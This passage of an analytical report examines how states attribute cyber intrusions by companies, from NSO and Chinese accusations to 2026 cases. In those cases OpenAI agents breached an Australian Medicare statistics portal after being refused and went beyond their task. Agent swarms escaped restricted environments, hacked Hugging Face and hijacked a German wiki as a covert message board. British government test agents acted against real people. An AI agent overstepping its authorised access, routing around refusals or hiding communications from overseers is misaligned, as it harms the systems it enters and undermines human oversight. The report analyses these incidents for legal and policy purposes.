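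Apple replied that it had never worked with any government to put a back door into its products and never would. The NSA declined to comment. The FSB published no technical evidence for Apple's involvement, although Russia wants accusers to substantiate their claims.

There was good evidence of some kind of attack. On the same day, Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that someone had infected the iPhones of several dozen of its employees through invisible messages that they did not have to open. Kaspersky did not blame any government. It later found that the attackers had used four previously unknown flaws, one of which depended on an undocumented feature of Apple's chips, and Apple fixed them.

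The undocumented feature is the best argument for the FSB's claim, because it is unclear how outsiders could have learned of it. Kaspersky said it did not know, and suggested that engineers might have used the feature for testing or left it in by mistake. Skilled attackers can find such features by studying the hardware. A company could introduce exactly the same flaw by mistake or deliberately for an agency, so Russia would need evidence from inside Apple, such as a request from the NSA, to show that it was deliberate.

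If Apple had knowingly built the flaw at the NSA's request, its work would be an act of the United States under Article 8. But if NSA officers carried out the break-ins, those would be American acts even without Apple's help, so the accusation against Apple adds little to Russia's legal case against the United States. It matters much more to Apple's foreign customers, who may stop buying its phones. Russian ministries soon told many of their officials to stop using iPhones for work.

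### Chinese accusations against American technology companies

China often accuses the NSA directly, without involving a company. In October 2025 the MSS said that the NSA had infiltrated the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. It said the attackers had first exploited a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service. The allegation resembles Russia's, but the ministry did not claim that the phone's maker had cooperated. Feng also quotes an unnamed Chinese expert who described two hacking groups operating from the United States without naming an American company.

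In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a state body, published three reports about Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the company and several governments had linked to the Chinese state. The centre claimed that American agencies and companies, including Microsoft, had invented the Chinese connection to win budgets and contracts. It pointed to technical overlaps between Volt Typhoon and a criminal ransomware group, to Microsoft's government business, and to Section 702, the American law that lets agencies compel American providers to hand over foreigners' communications.

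This evidence is weak. Criminals and spies can share servers and tools, and a government contract gives a company a motive to lie but does not show that it did. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged a link to the Volt Typhoon hacks at a private meeting with Americans in Geneva. Section 702 is the strongest part of the Chinese argument because it lets American agencies demand data from American providers. When a provider hands over emails under such a demand, the collection is attributable to the United States. But this power does not show that the provider broke into anything, or that agencies used it in a particular case.

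In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China called for a security review of Intel's products. It listed known flaws in the company's processors and alleged that a remote management component could serve as an NSA back door. Intel said it prioritized the safety and quality of its products. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, citing American proposals to add location tracking to exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The proposals are poor evidence that the chips already had tracking, but they give foreign buyers a reason to ask about it.

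China has a stronger argument about companies that American agencies control completely. In a 2022 report on an intrusion at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, Chinese investigators said the NSA had bought internet addresses through two cover companies. If that is true, the United States could not rely on the companies' separate legal status, because international law disregards that status when a company is merely a device for evasion. This would not show that Microsoft or Intel, which have shareholders and worldwide customers, are also such devices.

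### NSO Group and the state that licensed it

NSO Group is an Israeli company that makes Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without any action by its owner. It sells to governments, and Israel's defence ministry must license each export. In July 2021 a group of news organisations reported that NSO's clients had selected journalists, activists and politicians as possible targets, including President Emmanuel Macron of France. NSO denied that anyone had used Pegasus against Macron and said it sold only to vetted agencies for use against crime and terrorism.

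*The New York Times* reported in 2022 that Israeli governments had used licences for NSO's Pegasus spyware to win diplomatic favours. According to a 2024 report by the *Guardian* and its partners, Israeli officials had seized documents from NSO's offices in 2020 to keep them out of an American lawsuit. Despite these ties, most governments blamed the company or its customers. When the US Commerce Department restricted exports to NSO and other companies in November 2021, the State Department said it was taking no action against the companies' home countries. Yair Lapid, then Israel's foreign minister, called NSO a private company and not a government project.

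One good legal reason for this is that a licence allows a sale but does not determine whose phone the buyer will enter. If a Mexican agency uses Pegasus against a journalist in another country, the intrusion is Mexico's act, because the agency is a state organ. It makes little difference if NSO's system does most of the technical work, since the agency gave the instruction. Israel has not ordered the intrusion. It might be responsible under Article 16 of the ILC Articles for assisting Mexico's wrongful act, but only if it knew the circumstances that made the use unlawful.

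When the messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users, NSO claimed the immunity of a foreign government, arguing that it had acted for its government customers. American courts rejected the argument. The US government's lawyers, asked for their view by the Supreme Court, pointed out that no foreign state had supported NSO's claim and that NSO had not identified the states it said it served. A judge held NSO liable in December 2024.

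Politics probably also helped Israel. Several European governments had bought Pegasus and would have had to explain their own use of it in any large dispute. Israel was a partner of the United States, and allies could complain privately. A government that expects private complaints to work has less reason to accuse the home state in public. The complaints seem to have had some success, because in November 2021 Israel reportedly cut the list of countries to which its firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37.

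Israel did receive some blame. In 2021, Palestinian officials accused it of using Pegasus itself against three of their foreign ministry's staff, not merely of licensing the spyware. In Spain, a judge investigating the infection of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez's phone shelved the case in 2023 because Israel had not answered requests for help. The judge complained about Israel's lack of cooperation, the kind of failure that a due diligence claim would address, but left open who had carried out the intrusion.

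Western governments probably treat a friendly country's hackers more gently than China's, but the cases also differ in substance. Chinese agencies were allegedly i-Soon's customers, whereas the known buyers of Pegasus were mostly foreign governments. Washington's reaction to a Chinese company that sold intrusions only to other countries, under licences from Beijing, would better test whether it applies the same standard to China and to friendly countries.

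### The cues that recur

Accusing governments have relied on a fairly small set of cues to link a company to its home state. These cues often have more political effect than legal value.

| Cue | Cases | Legal value |
|---|---|---|
| Officials choose the target | i-Soon's requested intrusions | Enough to attribute those intrusions |
| Government contracts or payments | i-Soon, Integrity Technology, Xinjiuwei, Microsoft | Weak, unless they relate to a particular intrusion |
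| Staff with official contacts or a military past | Chengdu 404, Xinjiuwei | Weak evidence of a tie, none of an order |
| Targets that interest the home government | Most of the Chinese firms, the infected iPhones | Weak, since a firm may simply steal what it can sell |
| A law that can compel the company | Microsoft | Shows a power, not its use |
| A flaw in the company's product | Apple, Intel | None without evidence that the company left it for the state |
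| The home state protects the firm or refuses to help | Chengdu 404, NSO | May show a failure of due diligence |

If a company has a contract with China's Ministry of State Security, employs former soldiers and steals only files about missile design, these weak cues together make a state order more plausible than any one of them would. But the cues are not independent, so an analyst who counts each one separately will be too confident. A firm that employs former soldiers will find it easier to win military contracts, and a firm that wants more of those contracts will look for files the military might buy.

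The relationship between the two governments also influences accusers. American officials treat a Chinese firm's state contracts as a warning sign, as Chinese investigators do with Microsoft's, but neither would find such contracts suspicious at home. An American security company that employs former NSA staff and sells software to the Pentagon shows two of the cues before it enters anyone's network.

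## How governments responded when AI companies' agents broke into systems in 2026

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. Nobody at the company had told it to. Ministers in Australia, the injured state, had to decide whether to blame OpenAI, the United States as its home state, or both.

### The Medicare portal

The most detailed record is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in the United States), it turned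 to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It got in and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The government also said the data consisted of aggregate statistics. *When rogue AI agent 'scaled a fence', it reinforced Albanese's case* (Grattan, 2026) adds that the agent also interacted with two state bodies, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department.

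OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it sent an email at 2.42 am Australian time to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the following afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. On 15 September they confirmed that the flaw was real and reported it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, heard around 17 September, and the prime minister's office on 19 September.

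Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was in New York for the UN General Assembly, as was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Albanese phoned Altman and then made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. He complained that the company had taken too long and had written to a public mailbox (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He also announced a taskforce under his department and said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police.

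Five days later OpenAI apologised and promised its own Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that can penalise companies for not reporting cyber incidents quickly. It has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

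Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution, but it remained unclear whether OpenAI would be charged. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked on 10 November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

### Whom Australia blamed

Australian ministers consistently described the breach as the work of a company and its software. Albanese called it "an act of an AI agent" that had been told no, and said it was not "malicious" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the data to something behind a low fence, which the agent had climbed. "It was unintended. It wasn't asked to," he said (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI's breach of Australian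 health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*). A journalist at the New York press conference raised the possibility that a state was behind the intrusion, but Albanese had already traced it to OpenAI's research team and its study of public spending on medicine.

The taskforce's remit is consistent with those statements. The topics Grattan lists include AI firms' duties to share information, the adequacy of Australian laws and penalties, and the defences of Australian agencies. None of them concerns another state's responsibility.

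No Australian complaint to Washington about the intrusion seems to have become public. This is weak evidence of how ministers saw the matter, because allies can complain privately. Australia also depends on the United States for much of its defence, so a government that suspected American officials would have had good reason to keep quiet. But it would have had less reason to announce the breach from New York during the General Assembly, or to say so much about how the agent came to be in the system.

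Ministers criticised American policy indirectly. Marles called the incident a warning about technology "being developed without safeguards", and Australia joined more than 20 other countries at the UN in backing a call for control of frontier AI models. As Grattan notes, President Trump had rejected that message. The disagreement was about how to regulate AI companies, which assumes that the companies act for themselves.

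Even Chinese and Russian state media named only the company. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) relays Marles's comments without mentioning the US government, and Sputnik's *Australian Prime Minister Says OpenAI Hacked Medicare* (2026) names the company in its headline. Both are short news items that follow what Australian politicians said, so they show only that two outlets with a motive to implicate Washington did not take an easy opportunity to do so.

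Australia also dealt with OpenAI directly, much as it might have dealt with a government. In early September, Marles had visited Altman and other technology executives in California to discuss working together. OpenAI's security team already knew about the breach, but no Australian minister did, which helps explain why the government was so annoyed about the delay.

### Whether the United States was responsible

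On the public facts, the intrusion was not an act of the United States. OpenAI has its own investors and customers and is far from the complete dependence on the government that would make it a state organ. Studying another country's medicine budget during a training run is not an exercise of governmental authority. Nobody has produced evidence that an American official asked for the research, chose the website or could have stopped the agent. Albanese assumed that the research had a commercial purpose.

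The United States has not adopted the intrusion as its own either. Trump wants to leave AI development largely free, but that is a policy about companies in general, and a government can favour light regulation without accepting responsibility for everything companies do.

Australia would have had little more success with a claim that the United States failed in its duty of due diligence. OpenAI did not identify the intrusion until about eight weeks after it happened. Unless the US government was watching the company's internal test runs, it could not have known in time to stop the agent. The harm was also slight. Marles said the data was not particularly sensitive and had since become public. In any case, the United States does not accept that the duty is binding.

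Australia could make a better claim about regulation, arguing that the United States let companies test agents with reduced safeguards on the open internet without requiring close supervision. The International Court of Justice's climate opinion offers some support for this argument, if a court were willing to extend it to computers. Even then, Australia would be accusing the United States of lacking rules that Australia also lacked. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Pearlman that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models".

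Even if an American agency had ordered the intrusion, the two governments could still have disagreed about whether reading some server files and creating one small file violates sovereignty.

### Whether it matters that nobody intended it

The law of state responsibility has no general requirement of intent. In the International Law Commission's view, only the act of the state matters, unless the particular obligation requires a certain state of mind. If a government body had been running the agent, the state could not have escaped responsibility by showing that the body's staff wanted only published figures. Intent would still matter for some breaches. For example, intervention in another state's affairs has to be coercive, and it is hard to see how a government could coerce anyone with an intrusion it did not know about.

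Intent matters more when a company is running the agent, because instructing or directing a company involves a choice by an official. Suppose state A's health ministry hires an AI lab to compare what other countries pay for medicines, and the lab's agent breaks into a server in state B to get the prices. The ministry's request was lawful and did not include a break-in, so the intrusion would probably remain the lab's act.

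That result suits governments, perhaps too well. An official who wants secret information could ask an agent for it without saying how to get it. That request might be the only message written by a human, whereas if a human contractor had done the work, B might find a message discussing the break-in.

The best answer to this problem is to look at what the official knew. In 2025 a ministry could have said it did not know that an agent might try to get around a refusal. That is much less believable after the Medicare case. When conduct goes beyond an instruction, the International Law Commission asks, among other things, whether it was incidental to the mission. The break-in arguably is incidental if A's ministry asks for figures it knows B keeps secret and gives the job to an agent it knows will try to get past a block. No court has decided such a case. The request would also have to be for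 something the agent could not get lawfully, because otherwise every research task would count as an order to hack.

An intrusion by an autonomous agent should still be treated as someone's act. OpenAI chose the model, removed or left off some safeguards, set the task and connected the agent to the internet. The agent has no separate legal existence, so it is natural to look to its operator for responsibility. Deciding whether to attribute the intrusion to a state therefore means examining the operator's ties to a government, as it would if one of the operator's employees had carried out the intrusion.

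### Making developers answer for their agents

Criminal law has more trouble with unintended acts than the law of state responsibility does. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, points out that American hacking law rests on the assumption that a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. The main federal statute punishes intentional access without authorisation. A prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended to enter the Medicare portal, because the company found out about the entry two months later. In December Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still saw essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially regarding model developers.

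Civil liability is easier to establish because a court can order a careless company to pay damages without finding that it intended harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) sets out the economic argument that a company that expects to pay for harm will look for risks and build protections before it releases a system. Because federal AI legislation is moving slowly, suing under existing law is one of the main ways to get redress in the near term.

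California has gone a little further with AB 316, which stops civil defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026) supports this principle but thinks it is not enough when agents from several developers combine without a human authorising the combination. She suggests that legislators choose between making each developer liable for the whole loss, dividing the loss according to fault, or presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible. She also wants identity standards that connect each agent to its developer and a log of every handoff between agents. Both would also help foreign investigators establish whose agent had entered a server and who had given it the task.

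The online forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* makes the most far-reaching proposal. It would treat whoever runs an AI as having done what the AI did, in both criminal and civil cases. If a crime requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had that intent, even if no one at the company did. OpenAI would then be in the same legal position as if its own staff had done the hacking.

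This proposal would close the gap that Sokhansanj describes and give companies a very strong reason to be careful. But it would also make a company a criminal even if it had taken every precaution known at the time, and judges would have to decide what an AI model intended, which experts disagree about. The proposal is more persuasive for damages than for criminal liability. Somebody has to pay for an intrusion, and it makes more sense to charge the company that chose to run the agent than the hospital or agency whose server it entered.

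Australia's review recommended considering a milder rule, a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that. The offence resembles due diligence between states, with the company in the state's place, because the company would be liable for its own neglect rather than for the agent's act itself. If parliament passes the offence in the usual way, it will apply only to later conduct, so it will not cover the June intrusion.

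These rules would mostly place responsibility on the company, by letting the victim sue or prosecute it, and none of them would make an intrusion the act of the home state. An American law that foreign victims could use would also help the US government answer a complaint that it had done nothing about the risk. But a foreign government may be reluctant to go to an American court, particularly if the data was secret and the trial would be public.

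### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The Medicare case happened before a larger incident in July but became public after it. In the July incident, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists the Hugging Face breach among several incidents in which unreleased models escaped the restricted environments where companies were running them, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also hijacked a German wiki to use as a covert message board and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users.

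Chinese state media presented the Hugging Face intrusion as a failure of AI governance. The Chinese government has called other intrusions American operations, but that claim would have been hard to support here, because Hugging Face is an American company and an American agency that wanted its data would have had simpler ways to get it. A charge of bad governance also suits China better in some respects, because it requires no evidence that the American government ordered the intrusion and it applies to American AI policy as a whole.

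The charge that the United States failed to control its companies is legally closer to a claim about due diligence than to one about attribution, because it assumes that the companies acted on their own. But the United States owes no other state a duty to protect one American company from another. A foreign government would need an injury of its own, such as harm to its residents' data on Hugging Face's servers.

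Germany may be a better example, if the hijacked wiki was on a server there, because unlike the United States it accepts due diligence as binding in cyberspace. Germany would still have difficulty invoking that duty, which requires serious harm. Misusing a wiki as a message board hardly qualifies, though it is an alarming sign of what agents can do.

The Hugging Face case matters more for later intrusions, because after July American officials could no longer plausibly say they were unaware of the risk. This does not help Australia, whose portal the agent had entered in June. But if a similar agent broke into a foreign hospital next year and disrupted patients' care, the injured state could ask what the United States had done about the risk since learning of it.

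### When the agent belongs to a government

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed in 2026 that agents it was running had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. OpenAI's agent in Australia had also gone further than the people running it wanted, but the two cases are very different in law because the institute is part of a British ministry. Under Articles 4 and 7, its conduct is attributed to Britain even when it exceeds its instructions.

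An injured state would therefore only have to show that the institute was running the agent. Britain would be responsible even if the staff had meant only to conduct a safety test, just as it would be responsible if a police officer searched the wrong house.

The injured state would still need to show a breach of international law. If the institute's agent only entered a server abroad, Britain could rely on its view that sovereignty creates no separate prohibition in cyberspace. That defence would help less if the agent destroyed data, disabled something, or acted against people in ways that violated another rule. Britain is also trying to lead the world in AI safety, so it would look awkward insisting that its runaway agent had broken no rule.

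Joint testing is harder to classify. Suppose a government institute in state A designs a hacking test and asks an AI lab to carry it out on the lab's own computers. The agent escapes and enters a server in state B. If institute staff approve each run and can stop it, B has a fair case that A had effective control. If the institute only sends questions and receives the scores, the lab controls the test, and the escape is the lab's act. Governments increasingly want access to models before release, so records of who controlled each test may become important evidence.

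### What might have changed Australia's reading

It was easy to believe OpenAI in the Medicare case because Australia is an American ally, the data was mundane, and the company reported itself. We can only infer how governments would react without those conditions, mainly from their past accusations against companies.

If the same agent had entered a statistics server at the health ministry of China, a rival of the United States, Chinese investigators would have found an American company behind it at a time when the CIA's deputy director was publicly calling Chinese companies legitimate targets for espionage. In Microsoft's case, they have treated the company's government business and American surveillance law as signs of complicity, on weak evidence. They would probably at least have asked whether the research had a government customer. Albanese's assumption that the purpose was commercial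 was generous, though likely correct, and Beijing would have had little reason to make it. The legal result would have been the same in China as in Australia.

An intrusion into a military network would have put some strain even on the alliance. Marles described the statistics as behind a fence, personal data as in a "safe" and national security information as in a "fortress". If an agent researching defence budgets had reached national security information, Australian officials would have had to consider intelligence gathering as a motive, since military secrets are worth more to a government than to a company that studies spending. They would almost certainly have wanted assurances from Washington as well as from Altman. They would also have been able to say much less in public, which would have left room for rumours.

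A failure to disclose the intrusion might have mattered most. Australia's agencies had not detected it before OpenAI reported it, and the government's inquiry was to examine why. If they had found traces a year later and followed them to OpenAI's computers, they would have had a technical attribution to the company but would not have known from that what the agent was looking for. ABC News reported Gallagher as saying that officials became sure of the agent's activities only after OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, twelve days after the email. Without such a briefing, they might have struggled to tell a study of medicine spending from an attempt by spies to map a government network.

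A company that admits an intrusion only after someone else finds it will also have trouble being believed. Its explanation may be true, but a contractor for an intelligence service would say the same thing.

### Acts that help to show an intrusion was private

Disclosure helps an innocent company show that it was not working for a spy agency, because a spy agency's contractor would normally avoid it. OpenAI told Australia about an intrusion that Australia had missed, described the flaw and offered supporting evidence. But the disclosure became less convincing with each week of delay. The company could say that it had notified officials after discovering the activity, as Compton (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, but four weeks is a long time to leave a flaw open on a government server. Notifying a government through a public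 mailbox also makes a poor impression when the company's chief executive can speak to the prime minister.

Apologies and task forces are weaker evidence, since they take little effort and a guilty company would offer them too. Original records are much stronger evidence. If a company gives the injured state the instructions it gave the agent, the agent's full log and the names of the staff involved, investigators can check whether anyone asked for the data and who received it. The company could also let them interview its staff, show that it deleted what the agent took and accept the jurisdiction of the local courts. A company whose real customer was an intelligence agency would find most of this very difficult.

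Unrelated targets are weak evidence that a state did not direct an intrusion. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved in unexpected ways on American government websites, including two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) explains that they accessed only publicly available information there. An agent that reaches both a financial regulator in Washington and a crime statistics bureau in Sydney does not appear to have an intelligence mission. But a spy agency could hide one serious target among many trivial ones, so investigators should not rely on the mix of targets alone.

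Unlike the company, the home state can say publicly that it did not request or receive the data, open its own investigation, answer requests for legal assistance and punish the company if it broke the law. These acts have some legal weight as well as political value, because a diligent state would take them. Refusing to help does not make the intrusion the state's act, but foreign governments have treated protection by the home state as a sign of complicity, as American officials did with the Chengdu 404 hackers.

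If the company tells its own government first, and that government decides when and how the injured state hears about the intrusion, the injured state may conclude that the two are working together. Notifying both governments at about the same time would be safer. The home government would then know enough to act, and the injured state could not easily accuse it of editing the message.

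## Whether foreign governments see US AI labs as instruments of the state

Australia had little reason to suspect that the US government was behind the Medicare intrusion. A government that already saw American AI labs as instruments of the US state might have interpreted the same facts differently. It is hard to say how many governments hold that view, partly because "instrument of the state" can mean at least four things.

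### Four meanings of "instrument"

A foreign official who calls a US AI lab an instrument of the state might mean that the lab supplies the state, as a company does when it sells trucks to an army, or that the state can compel the lab, whether or not it ever has. A more serious charge is that the state directs what the lab does. Or the official might mean only that the lab is a legitimate target for spies, sanctions or even missiles.

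| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What it means for an intrusion by the lab |
|---|---|---|
| The lab supplies the state | Contracts, deliveries, early access to models | Little, though the state answers for what its own agencies do with the product |
| The state can compel the lab | Laws, orders, cases in which the lab gave way | The state had a power, which it may not have used |
| The state directs the lab | Requests, approvals, stolen data that reached an agency | The state answers for the operations it directed |
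| The lab is a legitimate target | A rival's threats, sanctions or attacks | Nothing, since the evidence concerns the rival's conduct |

Of the four, only direction would normally let an injured state attribute an intrusion to the United States, and only if the evidence concerns that particular intrusion. The other three could all be true of a lab that broke into a foreign server on its own initiative.

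A sanction or an air strike is better evidence of a government's views than a minister's article, because the government has to give something up to carry it out. A minister's article is in turn better evidence than a newspaper editorial or a businessman's speech. Official statements can mislead, because governments tend to say less than they believe before a summit and more than they believe during a war.

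### What Chinese officials have said

The clearest Chinese statement comes from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. In a signed article published on 13 September 2026 in the journal of China's internet regulator, Chen listed six risks from AI. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that he named two American models under the second risk. One was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself. The other was GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had released in May as a limited preview for defenders (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, OpenAI, 2026).

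Chen wrote that the two models mark a new stage in which AI makes finding flaws and writing malware much quicker, and that this creates serious risks for China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

His wording also separates the companies from the governments. The Chinese text, which the financial news site 金融界 reproduces in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), describes the models as products of "US technology companies". It attributes the ability to attack quickly and on a large scale to "some countries and organisations". Chen did not name the countries, and the organisations could equally be criminal gangs or AI labs.

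Two other passages come closer to treating the labs as part of American policy. Under his third risk, Chen wrote that foreign spy agencies use AI tools to collect Chinese data, and that Chinese users leak data abroad when they enter sensitive information into foreign AI products. He blamed these leaks on the users' carelessness and did not say that the companies pass the data to spies, though a reader could easily infer that they do.

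Under the fourth risk, Chen listed ways in which "relevant countries" hold back other countries' technology. Most are things only a government can do, such as blacklisting companies and controlling exports. But the list also includes building "closed-source ecosystems". In the United States, companies like Anthropic decide whether to publish a model's weights, so Chen attributed a company's decision to the country. This is weak evidence of how he sees the labs, because he may just have been listing everything that makes American AI hard to get.

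Chinese diplomats have been less specific. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay warning that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger and calling for continued limits on advanced chip sales to China. Asked about it two days later, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interest, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He did not accuse Amodei of speaking for Washington, which would have been a strange charge because Amodei was asking the US government to act.

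The ministry responded similarly to accusations of model copying. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the American cyber defence agency issued an advisory accusing Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The next day the spokeswoman Mao Ning asked the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations and smearing China", according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). She attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) adds that she had not read the specific reports.

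Three American security agencies had publicly sided with a few private companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, in a dispute that was partly about terms of use. Mao's reply did not mention the labs, although she could have presented the agencies' support as proof that the two work together.

China's commerce ministry uses the harshest language. In July it called American threats to sanction Chinese AI companies "a typical form of AI hegemony" and objected to the "instrumentalizing" of technology and trade, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). It was accusing the US government, however, and it used American companies to support its case. It said that nearly 200 start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open models, and it urged American officials to listen to business. An official who saw American companies as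 mere tools of the state would have had no reason to make that argument, although the argument also served the ministry's interests.

In private, Chinese officials were apparently more worried. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg report, says officials in Beijing saw Mythos and similar models as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic refused China access for ordinary purposes. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said China planned no immediate action against American labs but was preparing responses in case the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. These might include sanctioning American labs or adding them to a restricted list.

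Such a response would punish the labs for the US government's actions. Chinese officials could respond this way without believing that the labs take orders from the US government, since a government can also retaliate against another country's exports, such as whisky or soybeans.

The same sources said that China wanted to keep relations warm before President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, planned for 24 September. Chen's article appeared 11 days before the planned visit, so his restraint may reflect its timing more than his opinion of Anthropic. Chinese officials might be blunter after an intrusion or a failed summit.

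### Chinese commentary and military research

Chinese commentators outside the government are more willing to treat the labs and the United States as one. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. IT168's *周鸿祎ISC宣布打造中国版Mythos* (2026) reports that he said in a June speech that the United States had put Mythos into the Glasswing alliance to protect its own critical infrastructure. Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to the model, so Zhou was attributing a company's decision to the United States.

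He also has a commercial interest in making Mythos sound like an American strategic weapon, because at the same event he launched a tool that 360 presents as a Chinese answer to it.

The state-run *Global Times*, as quoted by ABC News, called Amodei's essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector". The newspaper was accusing him of wanting to contain China. That accusation is about his opinions, and a company can share its government's view of a rival, or hold a harsher one, without working for that government.

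Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute that foreign scholars link to the Ministry of State Security. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) worries that a few technology giants are gaining so much power that geopolitical competition may intensify. On this view, the companies are powers in their own right, more like the old trading companies than government contractors.

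The best-documented Chinese military writing on American models is about using them. The Reuters article *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that researchers used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train military AI. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents, some compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) explains that the researchers treated the American models as a source of expertise and used distillation to make small models they could run on their own machines.

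This is weak evidence about whether Chinese officers think the labs work for the US government. Running a distilled model locally avoids sending later military questions to an American server. But somebody first had to query the American models to get the training outputs, so the researchers either did not expect American intelligence to read those queries or did not much mind.

### Iran's threats and attacks

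Iran has gone much further than China. On 31 March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's military, threatened 18 named companies. It called American information technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). Such TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, reported that the Guards also called the companies espionage entities associated with the US government and promised to "annihilate" their offices in the region.

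That comes close to accusing the companies of acting under state direction, or at least of cooperating closely in particular operations. The Guards published no evidence with the threat, and their list of companies makes the accusation harder to take at face value. w.media's *Iran threatens US tech companies, Trump says war objectives “nearing completion”* counts 16 American companies and two from the United Arab Emirates. Palantir, which sells data analysis to armies, is an obvious choice, but it is hard to see what Tesla or the bank JP Morgan could have done to track an Iranian general. The Guards seem to have picked famous companies with property within their reach.

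Google, Microsoft and Meta, which all develop AI models, were on the list, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not. So at least one frontier AI lab, Google, has received an official military threat, though the Guards did not single it out for its AI models.

Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and a former commander of the Guards, has since threatened AI facilities specifically. In October he threatened American data centres and AI sites across the region if the United States attacked again, according to PressTV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026). He repeated the threat to CNN on 30 November. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*, he meant data centres that American companies are building in the region for AI.

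Rezaei's reasons were economic. He told CNN that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet" and that an attack could cause the greatest economic crisis of the century (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He wants to hurt American investors, whether or not a data centre's owner takes orders from the Pentagon.

Iran has already struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that did not serve AI, according to *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026). These strikes are the strongest evidence that any government treats American technology infrastructure as a target, and they make Rezaei's threats more believable.

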